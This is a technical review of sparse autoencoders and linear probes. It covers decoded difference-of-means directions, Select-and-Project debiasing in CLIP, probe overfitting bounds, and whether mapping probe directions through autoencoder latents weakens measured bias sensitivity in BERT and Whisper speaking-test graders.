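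Mayne and colleagues tried the reverse mapping, from an existing direction in activation space to a set of latents, and found that running the direction through the encoder gave misleading results. The encoder's offsets affected the output far more than the direction did. The most active latent had a value of 95 for the corrigibility direction and 89 for a vector of zeros. Mayne and colleagues proposed encoding the two answers in each pair separately and subtracting one code from the other, which allows negative latent values, but warned that this introduces the autoencoder's error twice.

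### Decoding a difference of means

Averaging those subtracted codes gives the difference between the two groups' mean latents, which one can obtain without a classifier. The decoder then turns it into a direction. Write mean₊ for the average over examples with the concept and mean₋ for the average over those without it. Adding and subtracting b_D changes nothing, and the average of a linear function is the function of the average, so

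W_D(mean₊(z) − mean₋(z))
= mean₊(W_D z + b_D) − mean₋(W_D z + b_D)
= mean₊(ĥ) − mean₋(ĥ).

The decoded difference is therefore the difference between the mean reconstructions. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) defines the reconstruction error as r = h − ĥ. Substituting h − r for ĥ gives

(mean₊(h) − mean₋(h)) − (mean₊(r) − mean₋(r)).

The first bracket is the dense difference of means, which needs no autoencoder, and the second is the difference in average reconstruction error between the two groups. If the average error is the same for both groups, the direction mapped back from the latents is identical to the dense difference of means. Otherwise the two directions differ only by the second bracket. The proof does not use sparsity or the meaning of the latents, so it also holds for an autoencoder with a random encoder. The reconstruction error could happen to remove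 something unwanted from the direction, but nothing in the method makes that likely.

Results from Zaigrajew and colleagues fit this identity. On photographs of faces, the dense and decoded differences of means both scored 0.83 for detecting attributes, where 0.5 is chance. In one test with watermarked images, however, using the decoded version lowered the F1 score, a measure of detection accuracy, from 0.77 to 0.63. By the identity, such a gap comes from reconstruction error.

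To get something new from the latents, the method has to select or reweight them, or use a statistic that is not linear, such as the median. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*, choose the latents that best distinguish the two groups, multiply them by a factor a, decode, and add the reconstruction error back. The resulting difference of means is the dense one plus

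(a − 1) Σⱼ (mean₊(zⱼ) − mean₋(zⱼ)) wⱼ,

where the sum runs over the chosen latents and wⱼ is a decoder column. With a = 1 nothing changes. With factors between 10 and 100, adding the new direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B produced the intended behaviour more often than the dense one did, by 2 to 16 percentage points across six concepts. There were only 50 test prompts per concept, so two points is a single prompt, and the new method had two extra settings to tune.

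### The case for encoder weights

Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that researchers have relied too heavily on decoder columns. Their method, Select-and-Project, removes a protected attribute such as gender from the image embeddings of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. For gender, they select 16 related latents and train a classifier to predict gender from the latents' values before the activation function. They use the classifier's weights to combine the latents' encoder weights into one vector v, then remove each embedding's component along v.

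Using the values before the activation function removes M(h) from the encoder map. The direction is then the same for all inputs, and the classifier's intercept changes only by a fixed constant. This makes v an ordinary dense direction, except that it must be a combination of 16 encoder vectors. Bărbălau and colleagues attribute the method's success to this restriction, because the classifier can use only what the chosen latents detect and is less able to pick up accidental correlations. They also suggest that the latents represent mixtures such as "human + male" and "human + female", and that positive and negative weights cancel the shared part.

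A test of Select-and-Project searched celebrity portraits by hair colour and compared the proportions of men and women in the top 500 results with those in the whole dataset. The KL divergence between them, which is 0 when the proportions match, was 0.114 before any correction, 0.146 after removing a dense direction from a standard classifier, and 0.079 with Select-and-Project. Hair-colour classification for the worst-served group hardly changed, going from 0.755 to 0.752, where 0.5 is chance.

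They also ran the procedure with decoder columns in place of encoder weights, using three ways of selecting latents. One, called Stylist, picks the latents whose values differ most between men and women. Another picks those with the largest weights in a linear classifier, and the third uses correlations with CLIP's match to phrases such as "a photo of a male". For each method, they removed either the 16 directions separately or a single combined direction. The table gives the KL divergence, so lower is better.

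| Selection of latents | Directions removed | Encoder weights | Decoder columns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stylist | 16 | 0.035 | 0.067 |
| Stylist | 1 combined | 0.079 | 0.099 |
| Linear classifier | 16 | 0.056 | 0.083 |
| Linear classifier | 1 combined | 0.104 | 0.103 |
| CLIP match | 16 | 0.165 | 0.096 |
| CLIP match | 1 combined | 0.123 | 0.130 |

Encoder weights did clearly better in three of the six comparisons and clearly worse in one. A mapped direction most resembles the case where a linear classifier selects the latents and the method combines them into one vector. In that case, encoder weights did neither better nor worse. On a second set of faces, removing 16 directions chosen by a linear classifier again worked better with encoder weights, by 0.042 to 0.105.

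Bărbălau and colleagues also report a 3.2-fold improvement over the standard way of debiasing with an autoencoder, which subtracts the selected latents' contribution to the reconstruction. For that comparison, they used a linear classifier to choose latents for the standard method, which scored 0.260, and Stylist to choose them for their own method, Select-and-Project, which scored 0.079 (lower is better). With Stylist, the standard method scored 0.061, but it reduced hair-colour classification to 0.528, close to chance.

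The method requires a new autoencoder for each model, and the step that combines the latents handles only attributes with two values. Removing one bias may also strengthen another, but the experiments removed only gender and did not test for this effect.

Success at removing gender does not show that encoder weights measure sensitivity correctly. In the one-latent example, the encoder row is perpendicular to the gradient. If the score is linear, subtracting the part of the activation along that row leaves every score unchanged, including the part that depends on the concept. Subtracting the part along the decoder column instead removes the concept's effect entirely.

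## Recoverability: are concepts easier to separate in the sparse code?

Labroo and colleagues conclude that the sparse code makes concepts easier to separate, but they published detailed accuracies only for the activations, not for the latents. We therefore have to consider how much a classifier would improve just from having three or four times as many inputs.

### The speaking-test study

The recordings come from BULATS, a computer-based test of business English. Trained examiners mark it from 0 to 6, and the marks correspond to Common European Framework of Reference levels, from pre-A1 to C2. Labroo and colleagues used the part in which candidates answer six short questions about themselves, their work and their plans. They had 1,657 speakers for training, 188 for development and 465 for evaluation. They also used Speak & Improve, a public collection with 3,068 training speakers. This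 collection contains no demographic information, so they inferred each speaker's gender with a voice classifier.

The BERT grader pools the word vectors of an automatic transcript into one vector and passes it through two hidden layers, with 600 and 20 dimensions. The Whisper grader combines the audio of each answer with its transcript, pools each answer into a vector and then pools the answers. The resulting 2,048-dimensional vector goes into a small scoring network, the head, which has a hidden layer of 64 dimensions. Labroo and colleagues studied both BERT layers, the Whisper head input and the Whisper hidden layer. On BULATS, the graders' scores correlated with the examiners' marks at 0.76 (BERT) and 0.79 (Whisper), and about 80% of the scores were within one point of the marks.

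The 13 concepts were three proficiency thresholds, gender, being 30 or younger, and eight first languages. The proficiency thresholds served as a check on the method, because a grader's activations ought to contain information about proficiency. Gender was known for only 1,256 of the training speakers.

For the sparse version, Labroo and colleagues trained one TopK autoencoder per layer. They chose the settings using data from the development speakers, balancing reconstruction error against sparsity, overlap between decoder columns and the share of latents that never became active. In the chosen autoencoders, 8% to 20% of latents could be active at once.

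### Accuracy on the original activations

The table gives the dense classifiers' balanced accuracy, in per cent, on the speakers they were trained on. The speakers' first languages are listed from highest to lowest accuracy at the Whisper head input.

| Concept | Whisper head input (d = 2,048) | Whisper hidden layer (d = 64) | BERT Layer 1 (d = 600) | BERT Layer 2 (d = 20) | Share of speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
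| A2 or above | 91.8 | 88.8 | 88.1 | 87.4 | 95.3 |
| B1 or above | 85.5 | 82.0 | 83.7 | 84.0 | 81.1 |
| B2 or above | 82.4 | 78.5 | 79.7 | 79.6 | 52.0 |
| Gender (female) | 85.0 | 61.8 | 57.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| Aged 30 or younger | 75.3 | 59.2 | 60.1 | 54.3 | 55.0 |
| Gujarati | 88.9 | 70.7 | 59.2 | 66.4 | 12.5 |
| Dutch | 88.5 | 70.5 | 66.2 | 65.6 | 8.1 |
| Polish | 81.8 | 50.4 | 51.7 | 50.0 | 10.1 |
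| Thai | 81.5 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 6.3 |
| Arabic | 80.7 | 50.0 | 50.8 | 50.0 | 10.0 |
| Japanese | 73.6 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 5.9 |
| French | 72.0 | 54.5 | 57.6 | 57.6 | 7.3 |
| Italian | 64.9 | 50.0 | 54.0 | 53.2 | 6.7 |

Labroo and colleagues called a classifier degenerate if its accuracy fell below 10% on either the examples with the concept or those without it. Such a classifier gives nearly everyone the same label, and its balanced accuracy cannot exceed 55%. They called the remaining classifiers weakly usable if their balanced accuracy was below 60%, and usable otherwise. The proficiency classifiers were usable in every layer. Outside the Whisper head input, the classifiers for more than half of the first languages were degenerate.

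They attribute the difference between the graders to their inputs. A transcript reveals a speaker's gender or first language only through vocabulary and grammar, while the Whisper grader also receives pitch and accent. They rule out class imbalance because the same labels gave good results at the Whisper head input.

The Whisper head input is also the only one of the four layers with more dimensions than there are training speakers, so a classifier can more easily memorise those speakers' labels. But memorising cannot fully explain the results, because it should work about equally well for Thai (105 speakers) and Italian (111 speakers). The classifier reached 81.5% for Thai and only 64.9% for Italian, which suggests that the layer contains information about Thai speakers.

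Labroo and colleagues report that no concept remained degenerate in the sparse code and that several weakly usable ones became usable. However, a classifier can avoid being degenerate while doing no better than chance. For example, one that ignores the activations and labels a random 15% of speakers "Thai" is right about 15% of the Thai speakers and 85% of the others. It is not degenerate, but its balanced accuracy is 50%.

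A change from weakly usable to usable would matter more, but it is unclear which concepts changed in this way. The table of sensitivities marks weakly usable classifiers with an asterisk, and the same five combinations of concept and layer have asterisks in both the dense and sparse halves. Either the asterisks in the sparse half refer to the dense classifiers, or none of these five became usable.

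### What the sparse code can add

The encoder computes the code from the activation alone, so the code cannot contain any information about a concept that the activation lacks. It may contain less, because TopK discards the smaller values. The code can only improve how the information is arranged. A classifier on the latents is in effect a classifier on the activations whose boundary can be nonlinear.

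A one-dimensional layer shows how a sparse code could make a concept easier to separate. Suppose speakers with the concept have activations of −1 or 1, and everyone else has 0. No single threshold separates the two groups. An autoencoder with two latents, ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h), gives speakers with the concept the codes (1, 0) or (0, 1), and everyone else (0, 0). A classifier that checks whether the two latents sum to more than 0.5 would then classify every speaker correctly, including new ones.

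This improvement is lost when the classifier's direction is mapped back to activation space. The decoder columns are 1 and −1, and the classifier gives both latents the same weight, so the mapped direction is 1 − 1 = 0. Better recoverability in the code therefore doesn't guarantee a better direction in the layer.

### Fitting arbitrary labels

A classifier with more inputs also finds it easier to fit labels that mean nothing. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how often a flat boundary can separate a set of points whose labels are random. His result applies to points in general position, which means that they have no special alignments, such as three points on one line in a plane. There are 2ᴺ ways to give N points one of two labels. In m dimensions, the number that a flat boundary can separate is

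2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, m)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For four points in a plane, this gives 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings. If the points are the corners of a square, the two exceptions are those that give opposite corners the same label and neighbouring corners different ones.

Dividing by 2ᴺ gives the probability that a random labelling is separable, which equals the probability of getting at most m heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With many tosses, about half almost always come up heads, so the probability drops sharply from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as N passes 2m. Every labelling is separable when N is at most m + 1.

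We can compare the 1,657 training speakers with this threshold before and after the autoencoder:

| Layer | d | 2d | m | k | 2m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT Layer 1 | 600 | 1,200 | 2,400 | 320 | 4,800 |
| BERT Layer 2 | 20 | 40 | 80 | 16 | 160 |
| Whisper head input | 2,048 | 4,096 | 6,144 | 480 | 12,288 |
| Whisper hidden layer | 64 | 128 | 256 | 24 | 512 |

In BERT Layer 1, the threshold is below the number of speakers for the activations and well above it for the latents. A random half-and-half labelling would almost never be separable in the activations but would always be separable in the latents if the codes are in general position. At the Whisper head input, any labelling is separable in both the activations and the latents. In the two narrow layers, the number of speakers (1,657) is far above both thresholds, so Cover's result does not predict perfect separation there.

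The threshold of 2m applies when the two labels are equally common, but most first languages in this study are rare. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) extends the result to unequal labels and to labels that depend on the inputs, assuming normally distributed inputs. With equal labels, random labellings become separable once the number of dimensions exceeds 0.5 times the number of points. With a 90/10 split, the factor falls to 0.255, or about 423 dimensions for 1,657 speakers. For Japanese, the rarest of the eight languages, it is about 0.18. The Whisper hidden layer has 256 latents, or 0.154 times the number of speakers, which is close to the factor for Japanese, and that factor falls further if the code contains real information about the concept.

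Extra inputs also raise training accuracy when perfect separation is out of reach. Suppose we label N speakers at random, half one way and half the other, and fit a least-squares classifier with p inputs and no penalty. Its expected accuracy on those same speakers is roughly

Φ(√(p / (N − p))),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the 1,256 speakers of known gender, this gives 55% with the 20 dimensions of BERT Layer 2 and 60% with its 80 latents. In the Whisper hidden layer, it rises from 59% to 69%. A random label could therefore go from weakly usable to usable just because the classifier had more inputs.

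### Regularisation and sparsity

These calculations assume a classifier without a penalty, but Labroo and colleagues used an L2 penalty, which makes memorising harder. Their results suggest that it had a strong effect. Arabic speakers are 10% of the data, and BERT Layer 1 has 0.36 times as many dimensions as there are speakers, well above the factor of 0.255, so an unpenalised classifier could probably have separated a random group of that size. Theirs reached only 50.8% for the actual Arabic speakers. The penalty is one likely reason, and another is that the activations may vary mainly along far fewer than 600 directions.

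The penalty may explain some of the degenerate results. If it shrinks the weights almost to zero, the offset b decides every case and all speakers get the same label. This can happen when a signal is present but too weak for the strength of the penalty, so a degenerate classifier doesn't necessarily mean that the signal was missing.

The effect of the penalty also depends on the scale of the inputs. If every input doubles, weights half as large give the same output, and the penalty on their squared length falls to a quarter. Latents that are typically larger than the activations would therefore weaken the penalty and let the classifier fit its training speakers more closely, even if the concepts were no easier to separate in the code. Labroo and colleagues report neither the strength of the penalty nor whether they rescaled the latents, so it is impossible to tell how much this contributed.

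A latent that is inactive for every speaker gives the classifier no extra freedom, so the effective number of inputs may be well below m. But the ReLU and TopK steps that make the code sparse also make it nonlinear. Without them, BERT Layer 2's 80 latents would be linear combinations of the same 20 numbers, and the classifier could do no more with them than with the original activations.

But rarely active latents make it easy for a classifier to memorise training labels. If a latent is active for only one training speaker, the classifier can use its weight to correct that speaker's label without affecting any other training speaker. At the Whisper head input, each latent would be active for about 130 of the 1,657 speakers if the full budget were used and spread evenly. Usage is seldom even, so some latents may respond to only a few speakers.

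### Held-out speakers and shuffled labels

Testing the classifiers on speakers who were not in their training data would show whether the improvement is real. BULATS has 465 evaluation speakers for this, but accuracy estimates for the rare languages would still be imprecise. If 6.3% of the speakers are Thai, as in the training data, there are about 29 Thai speakers, and the standard error of the accuracy on that group could be as high as 9 percentage points. The autoencoder would also have to be trained without the test speakers, because its latents can specialise in individual speakers.

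A second check is to train the same classifier on random labels, an approach that *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) introduced for studying language models. The classifier's selectivity is its accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, when selectivity is low, high accuracy may reflect what the classifier can fit more than what the activations encode.

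The original version of the control gave each word one random label and used it wherever the word occurred. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objected that the best strategy for such a task is to memorise a list of words and their labels. Each speaker appears only once in the speaking data, so memorised labels would not help with new speakers, and the control should score about 50% on them. Its score on the training speakers would be more informative because it would measure memorisation directly.

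The control with shuffled labels would have to be run separately on the activations and the latents, because how easily a classifier fits random labels depends on the representation as well as the classifier. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels dropped substantially when a randomly initialised language model replaced the trained one. If the sparse code improved accuracy on shuffled labels as much as on real ones, the improvement would not be specific to the concepts.

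A more careful way of shuffling labels would also help with the link between first language and proficiency. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addressed a similar problem with classifiers that predict success from a language model's activations at different points in a chain of reasoning. Success rates differ between positions, so a classifier could do well using position alone. The study therefore shuffled labels only among activations at the same position and tested on held-out data. All 50 classifiers did better than this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC for one model and 0.263 for the other. AUROC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

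For the speaking graders, we could shuffle the label "Dutch" only among speakers with the same proficiency score. A classifier trained on the shuffled labels could learn that Dutch speakers tend to be proficient, but nothing else about them. If a classifier trained on the true labels did better on new speakers, the improvement would come from information about being Dutch beyond proficiency.

### Held-out tests on language models

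The largest comparison on held-out data found no general advantage for latents. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, assembled 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether a sentence is grammatical. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 9B, using its activations at the last token of each text. Tasks had up to 1,024 training examples and, on average, 1,945 test examples.

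Kantamneni and colleagues built sparse classifiers from the 16 or 128 latents whose average activity differed most between the two classes. The alternatives were logistic regression and four other methods applied to the dense activations. For each task, they chose the method with the best validation score and recorded its AUROC on the test data, first choosing among only the dense methods and then among both kinds. Adding the sparse classifiers led them to choose one for 14 of the 113 tasks and slightly lowered average AUROC.

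Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether latents help when data are poor, which is closer to the situation with rare first languages. They varied the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%. Their procedure chose sparse classifiers more often when one class was rare, but average test scores did not improve. Sparse classifiers also did no better when the researchers corrupted some of the training labels.

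Sparse classifiers also often transferred worse to new kinds of text. One latent detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 when the text was translated into French. A latent that works for one group of speakers could fail in the same way for another.

Some results favoured the latents. In a collection of sentences labelled for grammaticality, about a quarter of the labels appeared to be wrong, judging by the combined answers of three language models. On those sentences, a classifier using 128 latents matched the corrected labels considerably more often than the dense classifier did, and a classifier using a single latent did better still. Restricting a classifier to a few latents may therefore stop it from learning some labelling mistakes. Across all the sentences, however, the methods were about equally accurate.

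This study does not exactly test Labroo and colleagues' method, because Labroo and colleagues' classifier could use every latent. Kantamneni and colleagues found that performance generally improved as they allowed more latents, so a classifier on the whole code might have done better, though it could also have memorised its training data much more easily.

Results on artificial data offer one explanation for why dense classifiers do well. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generated activations from 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. Some features tended to occur together, and some could occur only when a more general feature was present. Logistic regression on the activations detected the 4,096 most common features with an average F1 score of 0.974 on held-out data. The best autoencoders scored about 0.88. F1 combines the share of detections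 that are correct with the share of true cases detected, and a perfect score is 1.

The two scores come from different kinds of detector. The 0.974 is for classifiers trained with the correct labels for each feature, with a threshold tuned for each. The 0.88 is the average for single latents, which were trained without labels. Each latent was compared with the feature whose direction it matched best, and counted as detecting that feature whenever its activation was above zero. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained no classifier on the sparse code, so their result does not show that such a classifier would do worse than a dense one.

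This result weakens one argument for using the sparse code. Labroo and colleagues suggested that superposition could leave a concept encoded but not linearly separable. Here the features outnumbered the dimensions by more than 20 to one, and linear classifiers still detected the common ones almost perfectly. However, the dense classifiers had 1.6 million training examples, and every feature was a linear direction by design. Separation could be much harder with 1,657 speakers and concepts as varied as a first language.

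Tillman and Mossing (2025) obtained more favourable results for latents in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. Working at OpenAI, they trained an autoencoder with 512,000 latents on GPT-4o's activations, first for 136 billion tokens of text and then for 7.7 billion tokens of conversations. They then trained classifiers to detect harassment, violence, false answers to factual questions, and positive or negative film reviews, using 80% of each dataset for training and the rest for testing.

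The sparse classifier took the highest value each latent reached anywhere in a passage, a step called max-pooling, and used the 1,000 latents that best distinguished the classes. It generally beat a dense classifier that used the last token's activations, but did worse on film reviews when there were few training examples. Max-pooling was crucial, since latents read at the last token alone did much worse. Max-pooling the dense activations helped little, probably because a single coordinate rarely has a meaning of its own, so its highest value is not informative.

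Much of the disagreement between the two studies comes from this step. In Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments, sparse classifiers on the last token beat the dense methods 2.2% of the time, and max-pooling raised this to 19.6%. The figure fell to 8.7% when the dense methods included a classifier that used the whole passage and learned how much weight to give each token. Tillman and Mossing did not test that kind of dense classifier, but they found that ending the passage with a question about the category improved the ordinary dense classifier enough to match the sparse one when training data were plentiful and to beat it when data were scarce. In two of their four tests on a different kind of text, the sparse classifiers transferred less well than the ordinary dense ones.

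Max-pooling could not have helped in the speaking-test study because the autoencoder receives only one activation per speaker. Both graders combine a candidate's words or answers into a single vector before the layers that Labroo and colleagues examined.

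## Why the mapped direction shows less sensitivity

Sensitivity dropped most for "Dutch" in BERT Layer 2, where the mapped direction had a sixth of the dense direction's alignment with the gradient of the score. Either the autoencoder lost a real signal, or it removed information about proficiency that the dense direction had wrongly picked up.

### Three measures of sensitivity

Write f(h) for the output that the network computes from the activation h. The directional derivative along a concept direction v of length 1 is

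S(h) = lim [f(h + εv) − f(h)] / ε = ∇f(h)·v, as ε goes to 0.

The gradient ∇f(h) points in the direction in which the output rises fastest, and its length is the rate of increase in that direction. If S(h) is 2, a step of 0.01 along v raises the output by about 0.02.

The TCAV score of Kim and colleagues is the fraction of a class's images for which S is positive. It uses only the sign of S, so a direction that raises the "zebra" output for every zebra photograph scores 1, whether it raises the output slightly or a great deal.

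Relying on the sign also makes the score unstable when a concept has no effect. As Schnoor and colleagues explain, more data brings the estimate of S closer to its true value of zero, but the estimate is still about equally likely to fall on either side. They replace the yes-or-no count with the cumulative normal distribution Φ(αS), so an S near zero counts as about half. If α is 1 divided by the standard error of S, this is the probability that the true sensitivity is positive, assuming all values were equally likely beforehand.

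Labroo and colleagues needed a measure for a numerical score, and they used the angle between the concept direction and the gradient. For N speakers,

B = (1/N) Σᵢ [1 − cos(v, ∇f(hᵢ))].

B is 0 if the direction always points the way the score rises, 1 if it is perpendicular to the gradient, and 2 if it points the opposite way. S is the cosine multiplied by the length of the gradient, which is how steeply the score rises. B leaves out that length, so we can't work out from a B of 0.5 how many marks a candidate would gain.

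According to their description of the graders, BERT Layer 2 and the Whisper hidden layer each feed a linear output, so the score is g·h + c, with the same gradient g for every speaker. TCAV would give 1 to any direction with a positive cosine with g and 0 to any direction with a negative one. It would therefore give "Dutch" a score of 1 with either method and would not show the attenuation.

### Dense and mapped results

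The table gives B for the dense direction and then for the mapped direction, each averaged over five random seeds. An asterisk marks results that Labroo and colleagues based on weakly usable classifiers.

| Concept | Whisper head input | Whisper hidden layer | BERT Layer 1 | BERT Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 or above | 0.83 → 0.95 | 0.89 → 0.94 | 0.81 → 0.82 | 0.46 → 0.67 |
| B1 or above | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.88 → 1.01 | 0.83 → 0.95 | 0.63 → 0.71 |
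| B2 or above | 0.93 → 0.95 | 0.89 → 0.98 | 0.89 → 0.94 | 0.76 → 0.68 |
| Gender (female) | 1.02 → 1.00 | 1.04 → 1.01 | 0.99 → 0.99* | 1.11 → 1.09* |
| Aged 30 or younger | 1.01 → 1.00 | 1.02 → 0.99* | 1.02 → 1.00 | 1.06 → 1.06* |
| Dutch | 0.96 → 0.96 | 0.89 → 0.97 | 0.91 → 0.98 | 0.52 → 0.92 |
| Gujarati | 1.00 → 1.01 | 1.04 → 1.01 | 1.03 → 1.02* | 1.10 → 1.15 |

Of the 28 results, 22 moved closer to 1, three stayed the same and three moved further away. Many of these shifts are only 0.01 or 0.02, so the count is better evidence of the general tendency than of a change in any single concept.

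BERT Layer 2 has both the largest attenuation and the clearest exceptions. For "Dutch", B rose from 0.52 for the dense direction to 0.92 for the mapped one, which means the angle to the gradient widened from 61 to 85 degrees. For "A2 or above", B rose from 0.46 to 0.67. But for "B2 or above", B fell from 0.76 to 0.68, so the mapped direction showed more sensitivity.

The shift for "Dutch" is ten times the standard deviation across seeds, which was 0.04 with both methods. The shift for "A2 or above" is also several times its likely error. For "B1 or above" and "B2 or above", B moved by 0.08 in opposite directions, but the standard deviations were between 0.05 and 0.12, and five seeds are too few to establish either change. The increase for "Gujarati", from 1.10 to 1.15, is well within the variation between seeds.

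### What the autoencoder fails to reconstruct

Labroo and colleagues attribute the lower sensitivity to the autoencoder's training. A classifier only has to separate the speakers, but B requires the mapped direction to stay aligned with the gradient, and the reconstruction loss does not reward that alignment.

Suppose a layer has two coordinates, the first with a variance of 99 and the second with a variance of 1, and the score depends only on the second. An autoencoder that reproduces only the first coordinate explains 99% of the variance. But its decoder columns all lie along that coordinate, so every mapped direction is perpendicular to the gradient and B is 1 for every concept.

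Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, measured an extreme case of this in language models. In the middle layers of the models they studied, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance lay along a single direction, the first principal component. If w₁ is that direction's share of the variance, the unexplained fraction of the total is

w₁ × (fraction unexplained along it) + (1 − w₁) × (fraction unexplained elsewhere).

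Autoencoders reproduced the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the first term was close to zero. In Qwen-2.5-7B, everything outside that direction made up about 0.1% of the variance. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders left 33% of this remainder unexplained but still explained 99.96% of the total variance.

Autoencoders can also miss rare features. Korznikov and colleagues tested four autoencoder designs on artificial data in which some features were rarer than others. All four explained 71% of the variance but missed most of the rarer features. Rarity may also be a factor in the grading study, where only 8% of the speakers are Dutch.

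It is less clear whether this happened in the graders. The dominant directions that Delisle and Tan studied come from a few extremely large values at particular tokens, and the graders combine all their tokens into one vector before those layers. Training also adjusted the BERT grader's Layer 2 specifically to predict the score, so proficiency may be what varies most there. If so, an autoencoder would reproduce the score's direction well and lose smaller differences, such as those between first languages.

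This would explain why "Dutch" lost more than "A2 or above" in BERT Layer 2. At the Whisper head input, however, the cosine for "Dutch" stayed at 0.04 while that for "A2 or above" fell from 0.17 to 0.05. Labroo and colleagues do not report the reconstruction errors of the autoencoders they chose. Running each grader on the reconstructions would be one way to check for this kind of loss. At a layer with a linear output, the change in score is exactly g·(ĥ − h), so small changes for all speakers would mean that the reconstructions preserve the information the score depends on.

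### The choice of columns

The mapped direction must also lie in the span of the decoder columns, meaning that it must be a sum of multiples of them. This rules out very little when there are more columns than dimensions. BERT Layer 2 has 80 columns in 20 dimensions, so unless the columns all lie in a smaller subspace, they can produce any vector in the layer, including the dense direction and the gradient. In that case, the lower sensitivity must come from the weights that the classifier gives to the columns.

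Those weights can change the direction even if the autoencoder is perfect. Ignore the ReLU and TopK steps for a moment, and let the encoder be the decoder's pseudo-inverse, which makes the reconstruction exact. Suppose also that the classifier on the latents gives the same output as the dense classifier for every speaker, using the smallest weights that achieve this, as an L2 penalty would encourage. Its weights are then W_Dᵀv, where v is the dense direction, and the mapped direction is

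W_D W_Dᵀ v = (w₁·v)w₁ + (w₂·v)w₂ + … + (w_m·v)w_m.

The mapped direction is a sum of decoder columns, each weighted by its overlap with v. If the columns point evenly in all directions, the sum is a multiple of v, so the direction stays the same. If they cluster, the mapped direction shifts towards the cluster. The reconstruction loss determines where the columns cluster, and this loss does not depend on the score.

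For example, let the columns be (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the dense direction (0, 1) and the gradient (−0.8, 0.6). The formula gives a mapped direction of 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8), or (0.48, 0.64). The dense direction has a cosine of 0.6 with the gradient, so B is 0.4. The mapped direction is perpendicular to the gradient, so B is 1. Recoverability is identical for the two classifiers, and the autoencoder has lost nothing. The lower sensitivity might even be correct. If the concept switches on the second latent, it moves the activation along (0.6, 0.8), which has no effect on the score.

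Delisle and Tan found that a real TopK autoencoder can also build a dominant direction out of several slanted columns whose parts outside that direction cancel, because the loss is the same as for one column along it. Each of their autoencoders had 38 to 106 such columns, almost none of which reappeared when training started from a different seed. In four models, Delisle and Tan took the 50 latents whose removal most harmed the model's predictions and removed only the parts of their contributions outside the dominant direction. This reproduced 88–100% of the harm, which suggests that the harm came mainly from disrupting the cancellation.

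A classifier trained on the latents can also upset the balance between decoder columns. Suppose the columns (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) are normally active in equal amounts, so their sum points along the score's gradient, (1, 0). If the second latent also responds to something unrelated, the classifier might give it a weight of 0.2 and the first a weight of 1. The mapped direction is then the weighted sum of the columns, (0.72, 0.64), which has a cosine of 0.75 with the gradient. Equal weights would give a cosine of 1. Nobody has tested whether the graders' autoencoders contain such columns.

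### Random error in the weights

Random error could also move B towards 1, because a random vector tends to be nearly perpendicular to any given direction. If the error in a concept direction is r times as long as the true part, and perpendicular to both the true part and the gradient, it multiplies the direction's cosine with the gradient by 1/√(1 + r²). The classifier on the latents could well have a larger error than the dense one, because it has three or four times as many weights, estimated from the same speakers.

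For "Dutch" in BERT Layer 2, the cosine fell from 0.48 to 0.08. For random error to cause that drop, it would have to be about six times as long as the true part, which would make the mapped direction almost entirely random. The cosine between a random direction and a fixed one in 20 dimensions has a standard deviation of 1/√20, or about 0.22. If each seed produced a new random error, B should vary by about 0.22 between seeds, but the reported standard deviation is 0.04. With five independent seeds and normally distributed errors, the chance of a standard deviation that low is well under 1%. The mapped results for "B1 or above", "Gender" and "Gujarati" varied more in the same layer, by 0.10 to 0.12, so random error may matter more for them.

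This comparison rules out only errors that differ between seeds. Labroo and colleagues do not state what the seeds change. They analysed an existing copy of the Whisper grader rather than training one, so for that grader the seeds cannot refer to retraining. If every seed used the same 135 Dutch speakers, any peculiarity of those speakers would affect all five results in the same way.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, proved that for several kinds of classifier the variance of the concept direction falls roughly as 1/N, where N is the number of randomly chosen comparison examples, and that the variance of S falls at the same rate. But they held the concept examples fixed in their proofs, so adding comparison speakers would not reduce the error that comes from having only 135 Dutch speakers. To measure that error, one could resample the speakers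 with replacement many times and repeat the whole procedure for each sample, including training the autoencoder.

### A lost signal or a cleaner direction

Labroo and colleagues think the sensitivity is lower because a classifier on the latents recovers only part of the concept direction, so the recovered direction aligns less with the gradient. They conclude that measuring bias through the sparse code does not improve on measuring it directly in the activations.

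But the sensitivity that disappeared may not have been about being Dutch in the first place. Examiners gave the Dutch speakers 0.82 more points on average than everyone else, and an accurate grader will give them higher scores too. At a layer with a linear output, the difference between the two groups' mean activations has to reflect this:

g·(mean₊(h) − mean₋(h)) = mean₊(score) − mean₋(score).

The left side of the equation measures sensitivity along the difference of means, and the right side is the gap between the groups' average scores from the grader. The left side is therefore positive whenever Dutch speakers score higher on average, even if the grader responds only to proficiency. The equation does not apply exactly to the dense directions, because they come from a classifier, but they can also reflect differences in proficiency.

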